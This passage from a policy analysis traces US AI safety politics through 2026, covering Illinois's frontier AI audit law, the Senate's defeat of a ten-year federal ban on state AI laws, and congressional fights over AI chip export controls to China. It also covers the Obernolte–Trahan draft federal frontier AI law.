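Illinois went further than California or New York. SB 315 passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs* (2026). In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, AI safety experts said it would be the country's leading check on the large AI companies. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, had publicly promised to sign the bill and did so on 6 July, joined by legislators and advocates.

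From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law contains detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the reports. The law also requires an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates for employees who use it and quarterly summaries for directors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

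SB 1047 would have required annual audits. New York initially passed a similar requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but its final law does not have one. Audit requirements therefore failed in two states before succeeding in a third, where the governor was willing to accept them.

Illinois may also have been an easier place to pass the law. Newsom began his 2024 veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Pritzker had fewer local AI jobs to worry about, and a developer that sells to customers in Illinois cannot avoid the law by having its offices elsewhere.

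### Did the modest laws build a base?

Supporters of gradual reform can point to Illinois, where legislators based SB 315 on the California and New York laws and then added to them. Companies were already preparing safety plans for those two states, so requiring an auditor to check the plans was a smaller step than it would have been in 2024. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risks to requiring them to show that their procedures work. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). The state laws later served as models for a federal bill.

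The opposing view is that California's sponsors gave up the provisions that mattered most and that later laws have not recovered them.

| SB 1047's requirement | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes, faster | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, more strongly |
| Annual outside audits | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
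| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | No | No | No |

The record supports the gradualists on verification but not on liability. Within ten months of SB 53, a third state had restored audits and strengthened the whistleblower rules. No state had restored SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown requirement or fines that rise with a model's cost.

New York shows that a modest law can also hold back a stronger one. Without SB 53, Hochul might still have weakened the RAISE Act, but she would have needed other language, and the companies could not have asked her to match California. Illinois legislators faced the same argument for uniform rules but still went further than California.

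California's sponsors probably could not have kept the stronger provisions either. Newsom had vetoed them once, and there is no sign that he would have accepted them in 2025. The sponsors' realistic choice was probably between a law like SB 53 and another veto. It is less clear that the late cut in fines was necessary, because he might have signed a bill with fines of $10 million.

The Illinois audits are narrower than the ones in SB 1047, which would have checked compliance with a law that required reasonable care. Auditors in Illinois will check each developer against the standards that developer has published. They may catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, but they will pass a company that never promised the test.

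## The defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois could pass their frontier AI laws partly because Congress had failed to stop them. In May 2025 House Republicans put a clause in President Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have barred states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The coalition against it included dockworkers, evangelicals, AI safety groups and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and its members did not have to agree on what an AI law should say.

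### A ban inside a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the moratorium in 2024. Its supporters wanted Congress to write one national AI law and to spare companies from 50 different state laws in the meantime, but the bill neither contained a national law nor required Congress to write one. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, backed it, along with technology companies, their trade groups and investors.

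The clause surprised even close followers of the industry, according to *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted two weeks after voting for the bill that she hadn't known the ban was in its 940 pages. She threatened to vote no if the bill came back to the House with the ban still in it.

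Cruz and his allies chose a budget bill for the ban because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Opponents therefore couldn't block it with a minority of votes, as they usually could. Because the ban was already in the text, they needed a majority to remove it.

To satisfy the Senate's budget rules, Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving federal money for AI and broadband. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents warned that a state that regulated AI might lose its share of the existing $42 billion broadband programme as well as of $500 million in new money. The average state could then have lost $850 million, rather than $10 million if only the new money were at stake. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, asked for clearer wording, according to MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If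 It Survives)?*, but eventually found that the ban complied. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, thought that even Cruz's revised text put the whole programme at risk.

### Who opposed it and why

More than 130 organisations signed one of the joint letters against the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects their statements, which give very different reasons.

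| Motive | Some of the opponents | What they feared |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, bereaved parents | Losing state laws on chatbots and social media |
| Artists' rights | Writers Guild of America East | Losing state limits on AI in creative work |
| Labour | Teamsters, International Longshore and Warehouse Union | States could not protect workers from automation |
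| State authority | 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, legislators from all 50 states | Washington would take away their powers and perhaps their money |
| Populist conservatism | Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley, Marjorie Taylor Greene | Large technology companies would answer to nobody |
| AI safety | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Future of Life Institute | No government would regulate the most capable models |

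Civil rights groups also joined the opposition, as did a road safety group worried about losing state rules on driverless cars. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) counted 20 existing California laws and 30 pending proposals that the ban threatened. Dozens of unconnected groups were easy to recruit because they all had something to lose from the same clause.

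Republican opponents mattered most because Democrats were almost certain to vote against anything they could in Trump's bill. In a letter organised by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, the governors praised the bill and Trump's AI policy and objected only to the ban. Republican senators could therefore oppose the ban without opposing the president's agenda.

### The last two days

Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, was the ban's most prominent Republican critic. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act, which prohibits using AI to copy a singer's voice without consent. In late June she privately sent Cruz a proposal for a shorter pause that would spare some state laws, according to Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025).

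On Sunday 29 June the two senators announced a deal. The ban would last five years and exempt laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's rights to their own voice and likeness. Cruz was trying to break up the opposition by satisfying one senator whose vote he needed, while offering the other groups very little.

That evening two lawyers at LawAI, a legal research institute, published an analysis of the text, *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). They pointed out that an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A general law against fraud would probably pass that test, because it applies to telephone swindlers as much as to chatbots, but the ELVIS Act probably would not, since almost all of its burden falls on AI companies. The lawyers also noted that a comma separated the condition from the list of exempt laws,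 which suggested that the condition applied to every item on the list.

Suppose Tennessee took action against a start-up that sold imitations of a country singer's voice. The start-up could argue in court that the ELVIS Act burdened AI disproportionately. Even if the state eventually won, it might be unable to enforce the law for years. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it simply named more kinds of exempt law. But Blackburn had dropped her opposition in return for those exemptions, and she could not be sure that the deal secured them.

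On Monday, advocacy groups sent the LawAI analysis to Senate leaders. At about 8 a.m., Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with contacts in the White House, rang Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show. Davis and Bannon told listeners to ring their senators about "AI amnesty", and Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. That is an average of 90 per senator, a small but well-timed burst of public attention to an issue that lobbyists and state officials had been following for weeks. Bannon also rang Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she left the deal, and Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* follows the day almost hour by hour.

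At about 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that the deal was not acceptable. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the ban, with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, as co-sponsor. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m.

Bannon and Davis claimed the credit, and the Future of Life Institute's head of government affairs largely agreed with them. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed her mind. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that she said there were "problems with the language". The two explanations are fairly compatible. The lawyers gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and the broadcasters made it safer for a Republican to do so on the day of a vote on Trump's main bill.

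### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

The real contest was close. Democrats held 47 seats, and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, had said they opposed the ban. Blackburn brought the opposition to 50, one short of what it needed, since an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine then became the 51st. A few other Republicans had complained about the ban, so the opponents may have had more than 51 votes, but nobody took a count before the result was clear.

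Once Cruz had lost, his supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep an unpopular moratorium. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst who favoured the moratorium, said that Republican leaders had aimed for a 100–0 vote to reunite their party before the final vote on the bill. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had played little part in the dispute, cast the only vote against removing it.

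Chilson had a reason to make the defeat look narrow. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who was glad the ban had failed, accepts this account in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. The account also fits the vote count from earlier that evening better than the idea that almost 50 Republicans changed their minds overnight. Cruz maintained that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

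### Was it a win for AI safety?

On the Monday, less than 24 hours before the ban was defeated, Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, wrote that AI safety groups kept losing every major policy fight. In Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* he admitted he had been wrong and gave Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI a lot of the credit. But he argued that the real winners were opponents of big technology companies, and that the AI safety movement had been useful to them.

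Hashim's main evidence was Blackburn's behaviour. She accepted the ban when she thought it spared laws on children and artists, then rejected it when she learned that it might not. The deal would also have stopped states from passing anything like SB 1047, but she had not objected to that. Hashim therefore guessed that a ban limited to such laws, which target extreme risks, would have passed. He concluded that AI safety groups could win when their interests matched those of stronger allies, but would often lose otherwise. Mowshowitz similarly noticed that hardly anyone in the fight except the podcaster Joe Rogan mentioned catastrophic risk.

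Hashim is probably right about what moved the decisive vote. His guess about a narrower ban is less convincing, because it assumes that the other opponents would have dropped their objections. Sanders and her fellow governors objected to losing state powers, and a narrower ban would still have taken some away. Greene objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, which is close to what AI safety groups say. Democrats would have had little reason to help Trump's bill. The opponents would again have started with about 49 votes, and finding the two more they needed would have been difficult without Blackburn, but possible.

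A narrow ban would also have had fewer supporters. In July 2025 no state had a law like SB 1047 in force. Companies wanted relief from hundreds of state laws on hiring, privacy, deepfakes and other subjects. They might not have lobbied as hard to block two or three laws that did not exist yet, and Cruz might not have risked trouble for the president's bill to do so.

Opponents of technology companies and people worried about AI itself also overlap more than Hashim's argument allows. For *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviewed religious conservatives who object to building a mind greater than a human one. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, called it among "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could attempt. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump in March 2026 to defend state bills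 on "risks at leading AI labs". So some Republicans were willing to defend frontier AI laws for their own sake, though they had not shown that they could sway a vote in the Senate.

### The second attempt in Congress

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. Trump publicly endorsed the idea, which he had not done before the July vote. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the ban "a poison pill", meaning a clause that could sink the whole bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Child-safety, consumer and civil rights groups opposed it again.

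Scalise gave up in early December, before either chamber had voted on the ban. This time the opponents needed only 41 senators to block it, and the leaders negotiating the text had a strong reason to drop a clause that might delay military spending. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that the coalition stayed together because the ban again came with no serious federal standard. The failure also suggests that Trump's silence was not the only reason the ban failed in July.

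### Going round Congress

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which used federal agencies to pressure the states. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text.

| What the order required | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws | The department set it up in January and joined a suit against Colorado in April |
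| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws, due by 11 March | The department had not published it by May |
| No money from part of the broadband programme for states on the list | This depended on the list |
| A Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure rule that would override state ones | This also depended on the list |
| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when its own law overrides state AI laws | The FTC proposed one in July, but it was not final by late November |
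| A proposal for Congress to preempt state laws | The White House published it on 20 March, but Congress had not enacted it by December |

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that a president cannot repeal a state law. The order instead made state laws more expensive to pass and defend. None of its steps required a vote in Congress, so the senators who had stopped the ban in July could not vote them down.

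The order required the proposal for Congress to exempt child-safety laws, but it did not exempt those laws from lawsuits or the loss of federal money. When the White House opposed Utah's frontier bill, the 50 Republican legislators protested and local advocates put up billboards attacking Sacks, but the bill still failed.

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires companies to disclose their use of AI. Colorado had postponed the original law once before xAI sued, so the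 lawsuit may only have sped up a retreat that was already under way.

The FTC's proposal relied on its power to punish deceptive business practices. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might adjust the rankings to avoid the discrimination that Colorado's original law prohibited. The FTC argues that the adjusted rankings might be less truthful, so a state law that requires the adjustment conflicts with the federal ban on deception and is overridden by it. The FTC (2026) opened the proposal to public comment until 31 July, after both of its commissioners voted to do so.

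The coalition could do little here except object. A joint comment from EFF (2026) and other groups argued that the statement violated the First Amendment, exceeded the FTC's authority and invited officials to pressure AI developers informally. One consultant who commented on the statement told News From The States that it was more political pressure than law. A court may agree, but only if someone sues, and state legislators who want to avoid a lawsuit can write weaker bills.

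Still, the order did not stop states from passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois went further the following July. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a trade group's request for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). All three governors were Democrats, unlike Utah's legislative leaders.

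The proposal of 20 March needed Congress's approval, so the coalition could fight it there. It would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI and from holding developers liable when others misuse their models, but let states keep laws on child safety, fraud and consumer protection. The White House was offering many of the coalition's members what Blackburn had wanted in June 2025, while the AI safety groups would have lost the laws they cared about most.

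This is the closest thing to a test of Hashim's guess, and Congress had not passed it nine months later. He could still be right, because in July 2025 the ban's supporters would have needed only 50 senators to keep the ban in a bill that was going to pass anyway.

### Why blocking needs less agreement

Building a coalition to pass a law is much harder than building one to stop a bill, because its members must all prefer one particular text to the present situation. Members of a coalition against a bill only need to prefer the present situation to the bill, and their reasons can differ or even conflict.

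| | Ban on state AI laws | No federal law | National frontier law that replaces state ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofit | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Children's charity | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Dockworkers' union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Republican governor | 2 | 7 | 3 |

All four would fight the ban, but only the nonprofit would support the national law. Adding protections for children and dockworkers could win over the charity and the union, but the governor would then like the law even less, and toy companies and port operators would start lobbying against it.

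The 2025 coalition also found it easier to oppose a policy than to agree on one. Blackburn and EFF both opposed the moratorium, but they had spent three years on opposite sides of the Kids Online Safety Act. By March 2026 Blackburn had written a national AI bill that would preempt state laws on some subjects. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

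Blocking a policy also lets each coalition member make its own argument. Bannon could talk about amnesty for technology companies while the dockworkers talked about automation, and neither had to defend the other's position. They had no common text to negotiate, so nobody had to weaken their position. The main danger was that one member would make a private deal, as Blackburn nearly did.

But a blocking coalition has to stop every attempt. If it had an 80 percent chance of stopping each one, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 51 percent chance of stopping three in a row. Its members may also lose goodwill by winning, and they need that goodwill for other bills. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* reported that committee leaders were annoyed by Blackburn's reversal and thought her own bills had become much less likely to advance,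 though Cruz's committee did approve the Kids Online Safety Act a year later.

After the defence bill, Transformer predicted that the industry would have to offer real federal rules the next time it sought a ban. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that combined safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. An AI safety group promptly complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

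## Export controls on AI chips

In December 2025, congressional leaders left both the ban on state AI laws and a limit on selling AI chips to China out of the defence bill. A narrow alliance had campaigned for the chip limit, mainly AI safety groups and China hawks, who want to slow China's military and technological progress. Officials with similar aims had imposed strict chip controls in 2022 without a vote in Congress, and President Trump had since loosened them. By 5 December 2026 the alliance was close to getting three new limits into law.

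### The October 2022 rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse applications. Gregory Allen explains in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that a chip needed a licence only if it was very fast and could exchange data with other chips very quickly. Training a large model on thousands of linked chips requires both. A games console needs only one fast chip, so China could still buy chips for consoles.

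The rules also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. They covered goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan could not supply China with the chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer, could no longer sell there.

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) traces the policy to a few analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and at a commission on AI that Congress had set up. By 2021 several of them, including Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Chris McGuire, had joined the Biden administration. They turned their proposals into rules with the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. They had to win over the president and a handful of departments, but no legislators. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the chipmaking equipment, did not agree to follow until January 2023.

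Companies had little chance to object beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites urgency as the reason for not seeking public comment first. Nvidia's lobbyists were unprepared, and few other people were paying attention. ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November. A speaker in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* pointed out that many people outside the leading labs did not yet accept that more data and computing power would keep improving AI models.

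The next president could change the rules just as easily. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department withdrew a rule on chip exports to the rest of the world that Biden had issued late in his term. In August it lifted its own ban on selling two weaker chips to China, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had appealed directly to Trump. The administration had also closed the White House office that drove export policy under Biden, so the hawks had fewer allies in government to argue against Huang.

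### The GAIN AI Act

Supporters of the controls turned to Congress for a law that the president could not trade away. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. It would have made chip companies fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. For example, if Nvidia could make 100,000 chips in a quarter and American customers ordered 90,000, it could have sold at most 10,000 to China.

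In a joint letter that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked Senate leaders to keep the Act in the defence bill. They wrote about American start-ups and universities waiting for chips, not about the dangers of advanced AI. Nvidia had denied a shortage, but the groups quoted Huang telling investors that everything was sold out. They added that if Nvidia did have spare chips, the Act would not stop it from selling them to China.

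Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic also supported the Act. They favoured a clause that would let "trusted entities" ship chips abroad without a licence, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft would have counted as bootleggers in Yandle's terms, because they buy very large numbers of Nvidia's chips and would also have got them ahead of their Chinese rivals.

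On 9 October 2025, the Senate voted 77–20 to pass a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act. The House version did not include the Act (Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*), so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had been urging Republican senators to drop it since September (Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025)). Huang met Trump and leading lawmakers on 3 December, and the negotiators left the Act out. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* calls this a defeat for China hawks, AI safety advocates, Microsoft and Amazon. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

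That same month the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much better chip than the ones it had released in August, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it stopped H200 shipments to China.

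### Why a defence bill can help either side

Sponsors of a limit on chip sales do not need a majority that favours it if they can attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, and members rarely vote against the whole bill because they dislike one clause. A senator who opposes the limit still has reason to vote for the bill if the rest of it matters more to them.

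Removing a clause is just as easy. A senator who supports the chip limit but values the rest of the bill much more will still vote for the bill without the limit. The 77 senators who had voted for a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act were unlikely to defeat the final version just because it omitted the act.

The outcome therefore depends on the few people who negotiate the final text in private. The White House usually lobbies for changes at this stage, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia could lose in the Senate and still win by persuading the president and a few congressional leaders. It also had the last-mover advantage described in Groseclose and Snyder's model, since the Act's supporters had little time left to respond. The coalition against the ban on state AI laws had governors and Bannon's listeners to pressure Republican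 leaders, but the chip alliance seems to have had no comparable public following.

### Three bills in 2026

The hawks tried again with three bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January 2026 and later advanced versions of the other two. The table shows the terms negotiators had reportedly agreed on by early December.

| Bill | What it would do | Companies most affected |
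|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in data centres abroad | Nvidia and AMD |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Chip designers and operators of overseas data centres |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US limits on selling China chip-making equipment, then apply US controls to their companies | ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan |

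As first introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and let it block them by passing a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). But a president who wanted a sale could have vetoed the resolution, whereas a ban written into law would be much harder to bypass.

The ban is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers chips of the quality of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwells. Senator Jim Banks presents the bill as writing the president's own policy into law in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), published by his office. The GAIN AI Act had threatened sales that the administration wanted to allow, whereas the new ban by itself would leave the H200 policy alone and mainly stop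 Trump from changing his mind about better chips.

Some terms became easier for the industry to accept. Senators cut the ban from two years to 18 months. The MATCH Act would let companies service restricted machines in China with US permission, which an earlier version would have forbidden. The White House added the provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed any of the three bills by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

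In July senior senators put all three bills into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this as a major step forward, but the GAIN AI Act had got at least as far in 2025.

### The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that the US government was already investigating for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang admitted to an affair with her, resigned on 12 November, and returned 11 days later after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him.

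Huang denied ever believing she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. Megaspeed says it follows the law. On 1 December Huang told a House committee behind closed doors that Nvidia had obeyed the law, but he accepted that some of its chips had ended up in China, which Nvidia had long disputed.

Leaders of both parties now backed new limits. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised on 9 November to work to keep the three bills in the defence bill. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus, that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said new limits were very likely, and that Chuck Schumer urged quick action.

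The bills got into the Senate package in July, before the scandal broke, so the scandal cannot explain their inclusion. It probably mattered more in the final negotiations, where Nvidia had won a year earlier. By then, a leader who removed the bills after meeting Huang would have had to explain the decision on television.

But Democrats had also won both chambers on 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms before losing control in January. The election and the scandal came within days of each other, so nobody can say how much either contributed. The alliance had bills ready when the attention arrived, but it did not create the attention.

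### Where the defence bill stood on 5 December

In July, the House passed a defence bill without the chip limits by only 216–212. Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version that month because they objected to its cost and to the war with Iran.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three chip bills in the final text. House and Senate leaders had already approved them, and only Scott's consent was still needed. Thune began the process for a Senate vote the same day, using an empty bill that might carry government funding, the defence bill and a farm bill (Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). As of 5 December the leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

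Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and many Democrats wanted any deal to cut off money for the war. The chip limits could therefore fail over an unrelated dispute. McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 rules, had urged Congress in November to vote on each bill separately. Separate votes would have avoided this risk, but each bill would have needed its own floor time and would have been easier for Trump to veto.

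In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, estimates a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the measures will pass. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to start again.

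If the bill passes, the Commerce Department will still have to enforce it. By September 2025 the bureau responsible had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Nvidia would no longer be able to get the ban lifted with a meeting at the White House, but it could still lobby over how officials apply the rules.

### Lost sales and Chinese self-reliance

The controls cost American companies sales. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, although the company's sales there almost tripled. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The companies argue that sales to China fund the research that keeps them ahead, and trade groups say mandatory tracking would send foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* objected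 that the 2025 bill would have restricted even older chips designed to comply with earlier controls.

The more serious objection is that the controls help China to do without American chips. Allen set out the argument in 2022. Chinese designers could not win customers from Nvidia because their chips were worse, and could not afford to improve them without customers. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives them those customers. Allen thought this reasoning was sound if the United States blocked only the chips. He defended the 2022 rules because they also restricted chip-design software and chipmaking equipment, so a Chinese designer with plenty of orders might still have nobody to make its chips. Dutch and Japanese limits on equipment have been looser than American ones, a gap the MATCH Act is meant to close.

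Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* attributes this growth to the export controls. They probably contributed, but demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, and China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began in 2022.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, estimated that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. By May 2026 his department had approved the sale of more than four times that number to China. If his estimate was roughly right, selling to China would take some customers from Huawei but give Chinese AI developers far more computing power in the next few years than they could get at home. The case for the controls is therefore stronger for people who expect those years to matter most, as many in AI safety do, than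 for people more concerned about who will dominate the chip industry in the 2030s.

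## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

AI safety groups could campaign for limits on chip sales without falling out with unions or children's charities. They faced a harder choice in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) published a draft law. It was in some ways stricter on frontier developers than any state law, but it would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. The best-known safety groups joined unions and consumer groups in opposing it.

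### What the June draft offered

Obernolte backed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a national law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trahan came to support one because of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April with unprecedented hacking abilities. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she would accept preemption only in return for the strongest possible federal standard. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, came out on 4 June with two more supporters from each party.

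The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office sets out the terms. A company that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue above $500 million would have to:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they put people in imminent danger
- hire a licensed auditor to check its compliance and judge whether its plan was adequate

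Fines could reach $1 million a day. The reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, which would also license the auditors. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Other parts of the draft would protect whistleblowers and deal with job losses, fraud and research.

The audits went further than those in Illinois because an auditor could find a developer's plan itself inadequate, but the draft did not clearly require the developer to act on that finding. Trahan's office told critics it was willing to fix this.

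In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and general laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination, would continue to apply. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks.

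Bullock, one of the two lawyers whose analysis helped defeat the 2025 ban, expected courts to go further. Judges often consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. The Supreme Court once rejected California's limits on selling certain pork because they effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from doing. Similarly, if a state law forbids chatbots to flirt with children and a company can obey it only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development, even though it is worded as a rule about deployment. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace some Texas and Colorado laws, and might displace state laws on children's use of chatbots.

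### Supporters and opponents

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed it, told MeriTalk that a patchwork of 50 state laws would make the United States fall behind China.

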